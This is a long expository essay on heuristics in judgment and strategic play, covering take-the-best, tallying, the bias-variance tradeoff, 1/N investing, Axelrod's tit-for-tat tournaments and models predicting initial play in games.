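Before the 1970s, the word "heuristic" usually referred to a useful method for solving hard problems. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), researchers first used heuristics to make computers smart and later used them to explain why people reason poorly.

Gigerenzer's programme nevertheless has much in common with Kahneman and Tversky's. Both sides hold that people rely on heuristics, and that these have biases and sometimes fail. Kahneman and Tversky thought the rest of the dispute was only about terminology.

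At least one disagreement, about how to tell whether a judgment is good, is substantive. Kahneman and Tversky usually compared people's answers with the laws of logic and probability. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, propose judging a heuristic by how accurate and fast it is, and how little information it needs, in the settings where people use it. They call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of its environment. On this view, we can't call a heuristic rational or irrational without specifying an environment.

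The programmes also describe heuristics differently. Representativeness is a label for a way of thinking, while Gigerenzer's heuristics are step-by-step rules that a computer could follow, which makes it easier to test whether people use them. Kahneman regards heuristics as fast and intuitive, but Gigerenzer thinks people can also use them deliberately. A baseball player can catch a fly ball by running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. The pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 consciously used the same rule to work out that they couldn't reach a runway.

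Much of the evidence comes from different tasks. In the taxicab problem, the experimenter supplies all the numbers, and a formula exists for combining them. Gigerenzer and his colleagues more often study how people use facts they remember to guess facts they don't know. Someone could be good at this and still get the taxicab problem wrong.

### Take-the-best and tallying

One such task is to guess which of two German cities has more people. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, suppose that people use cues, such as whether a city has a team in the top soccer league. A cue's validity is the percentage of pairs in which the city with the feature is larger, counting only pairs where one city has the feature and the other doesn't. For soccer teams this is 87 per cent.

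Take-the-best and tallying are two rules for using cues:

| | Take-the-best | Tallying |
|---|---|---|
| **Search** | Look up cues in order of validity, highest first | Look up cues in any order |
| **Stopping** | Stop at the first cue on which the options differ | Stop after a fixed number of cues |
| **Decision** | Choose the option that this cue favours | Choose the option with more cues in its favour |

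With either rule, a person guesses if the cues don't separate the options. The table below compares Dortmund and Düsseldorf on four of the nine cues in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's data.

| Cue | Validity | Dortmund | Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team in the top soccer league | 87% | Yes | No |
| State capital | 77% | No | Yes |
| One-letter code on licence plates | 75% | No | Yes |
| University | 71% | Yes | Yes |

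Someone using take-the-best looks up the soccer teams, sees that only Dortmund has one, and picks it. Someone who tallies all four cues picks Düsseldorf, by three to two. Take-the-best is right, since Dortmund had 599,055 people and Düsseldorf 575,794. But Bochum matches Dortmund on all four cues and had only 396,486 people. If we replace Dortmund with Bochum, take-the-best gives the wrong answer and tallying gives the right one.

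To find out which rule does better overall, Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who had heard of some of Germany's 83 largest cities and knew some facts about them, then tested them on all 3,403 pairs. Their version of take-the-best adds a first step, picking the city you have heard of if you have heard of only one. It was right 65.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 65.6 per cent for tallying and 65.7 per cent for multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives each cue the weight that best fits the data. Take-the-best used an average of 5.9 pieces of information per pair, while the other methods used all 20.

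The first step, choosing the recognised city, can help people who have heard of fewer cities get more answers right. When students in Chicago had heard of only one city in a pair, it was the larger one about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose someone has heard of half the cities and knows nothing else about them. She can use recognition in about half the pairs and must guess in the rest, so she gets about ½ × 80 + ½ × 50 = 65 per cent right. If she had heard of every city and still knew nothing else, she would guess every time and get only 50 per cent right. In experiments, American students did slightly better on German cities than on American ones.

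### Why ignoring information can improve predictions

Gigerenzer and Goldstein's competition tested the methods on the same cities that supplied the cue validities and regression weights, so the methods did not have to predict anything new. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein set a harder test with 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries and how long different mammals sleep. Each method learned from part of the data and then had to choose between paired items from the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer give the average results. The method called Minimalist is take-the-best with the cues in random order.

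| Method | Cues used, out of 7.7 on average | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression did best on the data used to fit it but lost nine percentage points on new data, while each of the other methods lost four. Some of its weights reflected chance patterns in the sample, which statisticians call overfitting. Take-the-best beat regression by only three points on new data, but it used less than a third of the cues.

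There is a general reason why a simpler rule can predict better. The average squared error of a prediction has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose we apply the same method to many samples. Bias is the distance between the method's average prediction and the true average. Variance measures how much its predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the result that no method could predict.

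For example, suppose that pupils in one school average 52 on a test and pupils in another average 48, with a variance of 100 within each school. We don't know the averages, and have to predict a new pupil's score from a sample of five pupils per school. If we use the average of the five pupils from her own school, the bias is 0, the variance is 100/5 = 20 and the noise is 100, for a total error of 120. If we ignore which school she attends and use the average of all ten, the prediction is off by 2 points on average, which adds 2² = 4 to the error, but the variance falls to 100/10 = 10, so the total error is 114.

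With 50 pupils from each school, using the school's own average gives an error of 102 and ignoring the school gives 105. Ignoring the school is better only with 12 or fewer pupils from each school.

With five pupils per school, we would do better than either method by starting from the overall average and moving 29 per cent of the way towards the school's own average, which reduces the error to about 113. But to calculate that percentage, we would need to know how much the schools really differ. If we have to estimate the percentage from a few pupils, using information about the school can make the prediction worse instead of better.

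Regression has the same difficulty, because it must estimate a weight for every cue while allowing for how the cues overlap. Tallying requires only knowing whether each cue counts for or against an option. Take-the-best requires an order of cues, but it ignores how they overlap. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) uses this kind of reasoning to dispute the common view that heuristics save effort but are less accurate.

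The formula explains why simple rules can outperform more complex ones, but it doesn't directly predict the percentages in the table. It applies to squared errors, and bias and variance combine differently when an answer is either right or wrong.

Which simple rule works best depends on the environment. Suppose the four cues in the city example deserved weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is greater than all the later ones combined, so later cues could never outweigh an earlier one, and take-the-best would always agree with the weighted sum. Dortmund, for example, would score 9 and Düsseldorf 7. If all four cues deserved the same weight, tallying would be the rule that always agreed with the weighted sum. Take-the-best also does comparatively well when there are few cues and many objects to tell apart.

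### Dividing money equally

Investors face a similar estimation problem when they decide how to divide their money. The standard theory recommends the mix with the best balance of expected return and risk. To find it, an investor must estimate the expected return and variance of every asset, and how closely each pair of assets moves together. That requires 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The 1/N rule, a much simpler heuristic, divides the money equally among the N assets.

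DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this rule with 14 versions of the standard approach on seven datasets, using returns that were not used in the estimates. None of the 14 was consistently better in return relative to risk, in the value of its returns to a cautious investor, or in the amount of trading required. Errors in estimating the best mix more than offset the gains from choosing it.

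DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated, using figures typical of the American stock market, that the standard approach would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of returns to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. No investor has such records, and a market would be unlikely to stay the same for that long.

A method can beat equal division in some data sets without being consistently better, so these results don't show that equal division was the best choice in every one. The rule also doesn't help an investor decide which assets to include. A saver who divides her money equally among the funds in her pension plan will put 90 per cent in shares if the plan offers nine share funds and one bond fund, but only 50 per cent if it offers one of each.

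### Objections to fast and frugal heuristics

Take-the-best uses few cues once a person has ranked them, but ranking them can take a lot of work. To calculate validities for the German cities, someone would have to check up to 3,403 pairs for each of nine cues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that accounts of how little effort the rule takes leave this work out, although the rule's defenders think the ranking takes less effort than critics suggest.

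On new data, looking up cues in random order instead of by rank lowers accuracy from 71 to 65 per cent, which is worse than regression. Tallying, which doesn't use a ranking, is still 69 per cent accurate, so it is less open to this objection.

Leo Breiman and colleagues designed a procedure for sorting heart attack patients that takes at most three questions. It classifies patients as high risk if their systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91. Of the rest, it classifies those aged 62 or under as low risk, and older patients as high risk only if they have an abnormally fast heartbeat. The procedure was more accurate than some complex statistical methods. Finding the right questions can take a great deal of computing, but a doctor in an emergency room doesn't have to repeat that work.

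Another objection is that Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared take-the-best with weak alternatives. *Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) tested it on the city problem against methods from machine learning and cognitive science, including neural networks and decision trees. Take-the-best did well, but not noticeably better than these methods.

Defenders of take-the-best can reply that such a simple rule only has to match its rivals' accuracy, because it is much easier to use. This is a good reply if we want advice for someone working by hand, or if looking up each cue takes time. It is less convincing if we want to explain how people think. If the brain can process many cues at once, looking at them one by one may not save time, and accuracy alone is no reason to think people use the rule.

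Behavioural evidence that people use take-the-best is mixed. In experiments where people had to look up the cues themselves, some searched as take-the-best requires, especially under time pressure. Many others appeared to use more complex strategies or fitted no clear pattern. The evidence that people rely on recognition is stronger. When people had heard of only one of two cities, they chose it as the larger about 90 per cent of the time, even after learning facts that suggested it was small.

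Chater and colleagues also deny that the success of heuristics counts against probability theory as a standard of good reasoning. Engineers can use aerodynamics to explain the shape of a bird's wing, although no bird does the calculations. Similarly, probability theory can explain why a heuristic works for someone who has never heard of the theory. The example of the two schools supports this view, because we used statistics to work out when ignoring the school would help.

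Choosing the right heuristic is a more serious problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gigerenzer found that picking the player you have heard of correctly predicts the winner of about 70 per cent of matches at Wimbledon. But if that player is injured during the match, a sensible person drops the rule. Watching for every such exception and choosing among many heuristics may take up much of the effort that the heuristics save.

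Todd and Gigerenzer reply that each heuristic suits only certain tasks, which reduces the number to choose from. For example, a person can't use recognition if she has heard of both players. But this doesn't explain how she chooses between take-the-best and tallying when she could use either, and Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledged in 2000 that they had not yet addressed this. Without a theory of how people choose heuristics, researchers can often find one that fits a decision after the fact, but they can't predict the decision.

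### Does rationality require heuristics?

In *Inquiry under bounds*, on The Brains Blog, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that in many circumstances, though not all, rationality requires people to use fast and frugal heuristics. This claim is stronger than the usual defense, which is that heuristics are permissible or useful.

Thorstad argues against the view that rationality is only a matter of having consistent beliefs and preferences. On that view, when people neglect base rates or choose differently when a question is reworded, we should fault them rather than the theory. Thorstad thinks we should sometimes fault the theory, because it applies the same standard to a toddler as to an adult. Like Simon, he treats limits on thinking the same way as limits on physical ability, so they affect which ways of thinking are rational for a person.

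Even checking that one's beliefs are consistent can take too much computation. With 140 logically independent beliefs, there are 2¹⁴⁰ combinations of true and false, or about 1.4 × 10⁴². According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them all.

A defender of the traditional view can accept that nobody should attempt this and still say that consistent beliefs are better, so people should get as close to consistency as they can. Thorstad's position is compatible with much of that view because it is mainly about what Simon called procedural rationality. Someone can use the best process available and still end up with inconsistent beliefs.

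The claim that rationality requires heuristics is hard to defend in general, because whether a heuristic is required depends on what else a person could do. If she has to predict a pupil's score from data on five pupils per school, and can only use the school's own average or ignore the school, she should ignore the school. When take-the-best and tallying do about equally well, she has reason to use one of them, but neither is required. Someone with a pencil and a few minutes can solve the taxicab problem by counting cabs, so her limits are not a good excuse for answering 0.8.

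## Heuristics for playing against other people

An opponent who can predict a player's choice may change his own in response, whereas a city's size stays the same whatever anyone guesses. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2003 that simple rules would therefore fail against intelligent opponents, especially competitive ones. "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another," he wrote. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020), in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, tested this claim by having a computer play simple rules against each other and against equilibrium strategies.

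### Rules for games that people play once

Suppose Ann has to choose A, B or C while Bob chooses Left, Centre or Right. The table gives only Ann's payoffs.

| | Left | Centre | Right | Highest | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 90 | 10 | 20 | **90** | 10 | 40 |
| **B** | 50 | 55 | 30 | 55 | 30 | **45** |
| **C** | 40 | 45 | 48 | 48 | **40** | 44.3 |

Three simple rules lead her to three different actions:

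- **Highest possible payoff:** choose A, which could pay 90.
- **Best worst case:** choose C, which can't pay less than 40. This is the max-min rule that Simon described.
- **Highest average:** choose B, which pays 45 on average if Bob's actions are equally likely. A level-1 player makes the same choice.

Ann can use any of these without knowing Bob's payoffs. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) points out that someone who goes for the highest possible payoff could be said to believe that others will do whatever suits her best, but that this belief does not depend on what they want.

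A fourth rule does use Bob's payoffs. Ann first rules out any of Bob's actions that is dominated by another, then picks the action with the highest average payoff against those that remain. If Centre gives Bob a higher payoff than Left whatever Ann does, she ignores the Left column. Her average payoffs are then 15 for A, 42.5 for B and 46.5 for C, so she switches from B to C.

### Which rules earn the most

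Spiliopoulos and Hertwig compared ten ways of choosing: these four rules, level-2 and level-3 play, Nash equilibrium, random choice and two other rules. One of those two aims for the outcome with the highest total payoff for both players, and the other aims for the smallest difference between their payoffs.

The computer drew payoffs at random around an average of zero, for games with between 2 and 20 actions per player. The two players' payoffs were unrelated in some games, tended to rise and fall together in others (a correlation of 0.5), and tended to move in opposite directions in the rest (−0.5). The computer also hid up to 80 per cent of the payoffs, and players filled the gaps with guesses based on the payoffs they could see. For each combination of settings, every rule played every rule, including itself, in 25,000 games.

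The table gives average payoffs over all game sizes and amounts of missing information. The last column shows how each rule did against the opponent that was worst for it when the players' interests were opposed.

| Rule | Unrelated interests | Shared interests | Opposed interests | Opposed interests, worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete dominated actions, then highest average | 26.1 | 40.8 | 16.4 | −21.6 |
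| Highest average | 25.7 | 40.6 | 16.0 | −23.5 |
| Level 2 | 23.3 | 38.5 | 12.4 | −39.1 |
| Level 3 | 21.6 | 37.3 | 12.1 | −2.1 |
| Highest total for both players | 20.4 | 44.8 | 3.4 | −9.8 |
| Nash equilibrium | 18.7 | 43.1 | 1.9 | −8.7 |
| Best worst case | 16.5 | 23.7 | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| Highest possible payoff | 14.2 | 32.2 | 5.4 | −8.6 |
| Random choice | 0.9 | 7.3 | −4.3 | −15.3 |

The two averaging rules did best except when the players shared the same interests, where aiming for the highest total payoff worked better. Deleting dominated actions first made little difference, partly because large random games rarely have any. Aiming for the smallest difference between the players' payoffs was hardly better than choosing at random.

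Averaging works for much the same reason as it did in predicting pupils' scores. Errors in guessing the missing payoffs partly cancel out in an average, while a single wrong guess can change which outcomes are equilibria. When interests were unrelated, players who chose the action with the highest average payoff made the same choice as they would have with full information 37 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for equilibrium players. A player who averages also never chooses a dominated action, and doesn't rely entirely on one prediction about her opponent.

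The comparison put equilibrium at a disadvantage, though. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig left out mixed strategies because they are too complicated to compute in a one-shot game. Finding every equilibrium of a single game with 20 actions per player takes a computer about eight hours. Their equilibrium player therefore chose at random whenever a game had no pure-strategy equilibrium. With opposed interests and no missing payoffs, this happened in 21 per cent of games with two actions and 93 per cent of games with 20. In games that did have a pure-strategy equilibrium, the equilibrium player's average came within 5 per cent of the best rule's for all three kinds of interests. The study therefore supports the claim that averaging can match equilibrium with much less work more strongly than the claim that averaging beats equilibrium.

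The averages also depend on the mix of opponents. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig weighted all the opponents' rules about equally, including random choice, and the best response to random choice is the action with the highest average payoff. But the averaging rules' advantage over equilibrium doesn't depend on that particular mix. Averaged over every possible mix of opponents, the two averaging rules ranked at the 81st and 76th percentiles, and equilibrium at the 54th.

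### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

When the same two people play repeatedly, a rule can also depend on what the other player has done. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, a rule for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A player following it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1980) reported a computer tournament for rules of this kind, most of them submitted by experts in game theory. The players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got 0. Each of the 14 programs played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would therefore score 600 each.

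Tit-for-tat, the simplest program, won with an average of 504 points per match. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) point out in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that it can never outscore an opponent within a match. It defects only in reply to a defection, so it never exploits the other player more often than the other player exploits it. At worst it finishes one unanswered defection, or 5 points, behind. It won because it got many opponents to cooperate and lost little to the rest.

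In *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) described a second tournament with 62 entrants, who had seen the results of the first and no longer knew how long a match would last. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod advised players not to defect first, to answer both cooperation and defection in kind, not to envy the other player's score and not to be too clever.

### What later tournaments changed

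Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving programs from the second tournament working again and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs. A more elaborate version of it by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so Axelrod might have announced another winner if his random numbers had been different. Knight and colleagues also added newer programs, and concluded that the original set of programs had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat.

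Rapoport and colleagues found that the results also depended on the tournament's format. Using the scores from the first tournament, they divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and had the group winners meet in a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11 per cent of these tournaments, while the runner-up in the original tournament won 30 per cent. In a tournament restricted to the eight programs that never defected first, tit-for-tat tied for last place. Nearly all of these eight cooperated with each other throughout, so Axelrod's ranking of them had depended mostly on how they did against two of the less cooperative programs.

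Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by how many opponents they outscored, which put tit-for-tat last with no wins. This criticism is weaker because Axelrod had told entrants to earn as many points as possible. Counting wins also treats the game as a contest that only one player can win, when both can do well.

In larger fields, tit-for-tat did much worse. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes a tournament of 176 rules, repeated 50,000 times, that tit-for-tat never won. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran about 45,600 tournaments with fields drawn at random from 195 rules and found no rule that did well in every type of tournament. In standard tournaments, ten of the top 15 rules came from machine learning. Their designers had trained them against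 other rules in the collection, which gave them an advantage a newcomer would not have.

Glynatsi and colleagues kept some of Axelrod's advice, such as not defecting first unless matches are short or mistakes are common. But they concluded that players can be clever and a little envious, and should adapt to the mix of opponents they face. Winners typically cooperated about as often as the average player in their tournament.

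### Mistakes and win-stay, lose-shift

Tit-for-tat also works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose Ann and Bob both use it, and Ann defects by accident in round 2. In the table, C means cooperate, D means defect, and Ann's move is listed first.

| Round | Both use tit-for-tat | Both use win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (Ann's mistake) | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | D, D |
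| 4 | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C |

When two players both use tit-for-tat, a mistake leads them to take turns punishing each other until another mistake breaks the pattern. If both occasionally make mistakes, they spend equal time in all four combinations of moves over a long match. They then average 2.25 points a round, no better than if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats her last move if it earned her 3 or 5 points, and otherwise switches. Ann's mistaken defection earns her 5 points, so she defects again, while Bob gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1 point, so both switch back to cooperating. The rule is a simple form of satisficing with a fixed aspiration level between 1 and 3. Nowak and Sigmund report in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) that the rule was unexpectedly successful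 in evolutionary simulations, where successful rules spread and mutation introduced new ones.

Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against someone who always defects. The player is never satisfied, so she alternates between cooperating for 0 points and defecting for 1. She averages half a point a round and her opponent averages 3. A tit-for-tat player loses only the first round to this opponent and then gets 1 point a round. So even the choice between these two rules depends on whether mistakes or constant defectors are more common.

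### Opponents who know the rule

An opponent who knows which of these rules a player follows can predict her move and choose the best reply. Suppose Ann's first table describes a game of pure conflict, in which Bob gains whatever she loses. If he knows that she aims for the highest possible payoff, he expects A and plays Centre, which leaves her with 10. If he knows that she aims for the highest average, he expects B and plays Right, which leaves her with 30. Choosing the best worst case is the safest of the three rules, but it still gives her only 40.

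Ann can do better by mixing. If she plays A about 6 per cent of the time, B 12 per cent and C 82 per cent, she gets about 44 on average whatever Bob does. This is her equilibrium strategy, and Bob gains nothing by knowing it as long as he can't predict her individual choices. In games of pure conflict, this is a strong argument for equilibrium and against any predictable rule. In other games, an equilibrium strategy generally doesn't protect a player in this way.

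Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's results show how much being predictable can lower a player's payoff. The table gives the average payoff to the player using the rule on the left when the players' interests were opposed, but not completely.

| | Against highest average | Against level 2 | Against level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest average** | 10.4 | −23.5 | 18.2 |
| **Level 2** | 66.1 | 7.2 | −39.1 |
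| **Level 3** | −1.7 | 73.8 | 7.7 |

When a level-2 player is right that her opponent will pick the highest average, she earns 66.1 and the opponent loses 23.5. But a level-3 player beats her even more heavily, and a player who picks the highest average beats level 3. None of the three rules is best against all the others, so how good a rule is depends on which rules other people use.

The same is true when players could gain by cooperating. When the players' interests were unrelated, two players who both aimed for the highest total earned 73.9 each, about three times as much as two who both used the highest average. But when the two kinds met, the player aiming for the highest total got 13.4 and the other got 37.6.

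The problem may get worse over time. *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010) points out that if rules compete and the most successful survive, one competitor may be a fully rational player who looks ahead. A rule that such a player can exploit would be at a disadvantage, however well it does against other simple rules.

### When predictability does little harm

How much a player loses by being predictable depends on how far the players' interests conflict. In Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's games with unrelated interests, a player who chose the action with the highest average payoff earned 24.0 against an opponent using the same rule and 23.4 against a level-2 player who predicted her choice. With shared interests, her payoff rose from 41.0 to 74.1 because an opponent who predicted her choice could coordinate with her.

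Tit-for-tat is also hard to exploit. An opponent who knows that a player is using it and that the game lasts 200 rounds does best by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. The opponent then scores 602 and tit-for-tat scores 597, only 3 points less than it would get from full cooperation. A player who always cooperated would score 0 against an opponent who knew this and defected every time.

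Predictability can even be an advantage. In the earlier example of two firms, a firm known to produce 60 whatever happens earns twice as much as a rival that makes its best response. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) similarly finds that making the best response to a player who chooses the option with the best worst case doesn't always mean doing better than that player.

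*Unbeatable Imitation* makes a related argument about players who copy whichever action earned more in the last round. In many games where both players have the same options and payoffs, even an opponent who knows this rule and cares only about getting ahead can never build a total lead larger than the largest lead possible in a single round. These games include duopolies and every symmetric game with two actions. Rock-paper-scissors is an exception, because the imitator copies the opponent's last winning move and the opponent can win every round by playing whatever beats it.

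But an imitator who stays close to her opponent may still earn very little. In the market with two firms, the firm that produces more also earns more as long as the price is above zero. If an imitator produces 40 and her rival produces 60, she earns 800 and the rival earns 1,200. She is never more than 400 behind, but once she copies the rival's 60, the price falls to zero and neither firm earns anything.

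### Opponents with limits of their own

An opponent can exploit a rule only if he knows which one the player is using, and in a one-shot game he has no past choices to learn from. If he guesses wrong, he can do badly. Level-2 players earned a lot from opponents who used the highest average, but across all opponents with opposed interests they earned 12.4 on average, compared with 16.0 for players who used the highest average. For repeated games, researchers have designed extortionate rules meant to secure a larger share than the other player gets. Glynatsi and colleagues report that these rules typically do badly in tournaments, and suggest the reason is that they are designed to exploit every opponent and can't return to cooperation with strong ones.

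Simple rules also benefit when players don't know each other's payoffs. Bob has to know Ann's payoffs as well as her rule to predict that she will choose B. Ann has the same difficulty predicting Bob, but she needs only her own payoffs to find the option with the highest average. When Spiliopoulos and Hertwig let players see all their own payoffs but hid some of their opponents', the averaging rules did even better relative to the others.

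These replies are good reasons to use a simple rule in an unfamiliar game against a stranger, but they are weaker when the rule is common and opponents have time to study it. The highest-average rule was the most common, or tied for most common, in six of the 11 analyses of experiments that Spiliopoulos and Hertwig list, so it is a reasonable first guess about a stranger who is new to a game. The newspaper readers who first tried the guessing game on friends showed that a little research into how others play can help. Random payoffs also leave out much of the information an opponent could use in practice. Someone who sells houses for a living, for example, knows roughly what buyers want and which rules they tend to follow, and has good reason to learn more.

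## Which models best predict play in new games

A reasonable first guess is that a stranger playing a new game will choose the action with the highest average payoff. Level-k, cognitive hierarchy and QRE models make fuller predictions, but researchers rarely tested them against each other. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, searched 1,805 citations and found only three studies that compared how well two or more of the main models predicted choices outside the data used to fit them.

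### Scoring a prediction

To compare models fairly, researchers split the games into two groups. They use the first group to set each model's parameters, such as the precision in QRE, then test how well the model predicts choices in the second group. They repeat this with different splits and average the results.

Testing models on new games guards against overfitting. In Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison, a model had the same rank on new games as on the games used to fit it only 45 per cent of the time. One model with eight parameters ranked fifth on the games used for fitting and 14th on the new ones.

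The simplest score is how often a model picks the right action, but this treats an action that 51 per cent of people chose the same as one that 99 per cent chose. Squared error avoids this by comparing the predicted share of people choosing each action with the actual share. Another score is likelihood, the probability the model gave to the choices people made. Suppose seven people choose A and three choose B. A model that predicts a 70 per cent chance of A gives these choices a probability of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.00222. Random guessing gives them 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, so the model's likelihood is 2.3 times as high. With 1,000 people in the same proportions, it would be more than 10³⁵ times as high.

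### Completeness

No model can predict every choice from the payoffs, because different people choose differently in the same game. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55 per cent accuracy would be impressive for share prices and terrible for the movements of planets. They therefore measure a model's completeness, the share of the achievable improvement over guessing that it delivers:

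completeness = (error from guessing − model's error) / (error from guessing − lowest achievable error)

Researchers can estimate the lowest achievable error in a game by finding the most common action in one part of the data and predicting that everyone in the rest of the data will choose it. This works only if many people have played the same game.

In 359 games with three actions, none of them strictly dominated, random guesses were wrong 66 per cent of the time, the cognitive hierarchy model 49 per cent and the best achievable prediction 41 per cent. The model therefore made 17 of the 25 percentage points of possible improvement over guessing, a completeness of 68 per cent. In 175 games where one action had a much higher average payoff than the others, the model was wrong 28 per cent of the time and the best prediction 27 per cent, so completeness was 97 per cent. Completeness depends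 on the games and on what researchers know about the players, as well as on the model, since better information about each person would lower the achievable error.

### Ten experiments pooled

Wright and Leyton-Brown combined data from ten earlier experiments, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. In 82 per cent of the games, at least one person chose an action that is not part of any Nash equilibrium, so the data had a likelihood of zero under the theory. They therefore added a chance that each player chooses at random, and the chance that best fitted the data was well over half. They also tried using whichever equilibrium best fitted the results. Even then, Nash equilibrium did significantly worse than the best of the established behavioural models in six of the ten experiments.

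Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models scored about the same. They predicted better than QRE on the pooled data but worse in several individual experiments. The best of the established models was quantal level-k, which Stahl and Wilson proposed in 1994. In it, players take up to two steps of reasoning and make QRE-style mistakes. Wright and Leyton-Brown then tried many variations and recommended a simpler one, a cognitive hierarchy model with the same kind of mistakes.

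| Model | Adjustable numbers | Likelihood compared with guessing | Average gain per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy without mistakes | 1 | 10⁹⁰ | 16% |
| Quantal level-k | 5 | 10¹⁰⁹ | 20% |
| Cognitive hierarchy with mistakes | 2 | 10¹¹⁰ | 20% |
| Highest-scoring variation | 7 | 10¹¹³ | 21% |

The last column converts each ratio to an average per choice, based on the roughly 1,400 choices in a test group. The best model gave a typical choice about 21 per cent more probability than random guessing did, and the simplest gave it 16 per cent more. Allowing for mistakes clearly improved the predictions, but adding five more adjustable parameters improved them very little.

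The results also cast doubt on the suggestion by Camerer and colleagues that people take 1.5 steps on average. The average that worked best in their model was between 0.70 and 0.76, which puts almost half of all players at level 0. This is partly because only level-0 players in that model fail to best respond to their beliefs, so any mistake counts as level-0 play. But models that allowed mistakes at every level still put about a third of players at level 0.

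Crawford and colleagues, by contrast, think level 0 exists mainly in other players' minds. Wright and Leyton-Brown accept that their high estimate of the share of level-0 players could mean the models are wrong, but they believe many people choose without thinking about their opponent. Such people need not choose at random. For example, someone who always goes for the highest possible payoff fits none of the levels well, so a model may treat her as level 0. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* points out that how level-0 players behave matters for the whole model, because higher-level players respond to what they think level-0 players will do.

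The contest left out Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games because they have up to 800 actions per player and required too much computation. These games provide some of the strongest evidence for level-k reasoning.

### Searching for games where level 1 fails

Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, used machine learning to find out what existing models miss. They predicted only the most common action in each game. They began with 86 three-action games from earlier laboratory experiments, and Level 1 predicted correctly in 62 of them. A decision tree, which is a series of computer-selected yes-or-no questions about the game, did somewhat better.

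In nine games, the tree predicted play correctly and level 1 did not. In all nine, people preferred an action with a slightly lower average payoff than the level-1 action but less variable payoffs. In one of these games, the level-1 action paid 40, 100 or 0, depending on the opponent, for an average of 46.7, but 81 per cent of people chose an action that paid 45, 50 or 21, for an average of 38.7. Fudenberg and Liang therefore added risk aversion to level 1 by raising each payoff to a power below one. With a power of 0.625, the average in this game becomes 9.3 for the original level-1 action and 9.7 for the safer one, so the model predicts the safer action.

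They next tested the model on 200 games with random payoffs, played by people on Amazon's online labour platform, Mechanical Turk. It did so well that they built 200 games in which play would be harder to predict. They trained an algorithm to estimate how often people would choose the action the model predicted, then generated games until they had 200 in which the estimated share was no more than half. About 40 people played each one.

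The table shows how often each rule picked the most common action. The "best equilibrium" rule picks the equilibrium that is better for both players than any other, and guesses if there isn't one.

| Rule | Laboratory games | Random games | Designed games | All 486 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Any equilibrium without mixing | 42% | 57% | 43% | 49% |
| Level 1 | 72% | 87% | 36% | 64% |
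| Level 1 with risk aversion | 79% | 92% | 38% | 68% |
| Best equilibrium | 38% | – | 65% | 56% |
| Combined rule | 82% | – | – | 79% |

In the designed games, level 1 was hardly better than guessing. These are the payoffs to the row player in one of them:

| | A | B | C | Average | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 90 | 30 | 45 | 55 | 72% |
| **B** | 80 | 55 | 37 | 57.3 | 28% |
| **C** | 30 | 5 | 70 | 35 | 0% |

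The column player faces the same payoffs, so both get 90 if both choose A. This is the best outcome for each player and also an equilibrium. Level 1 predicts B because B's average payoff is slightly higher, but most people chose A.

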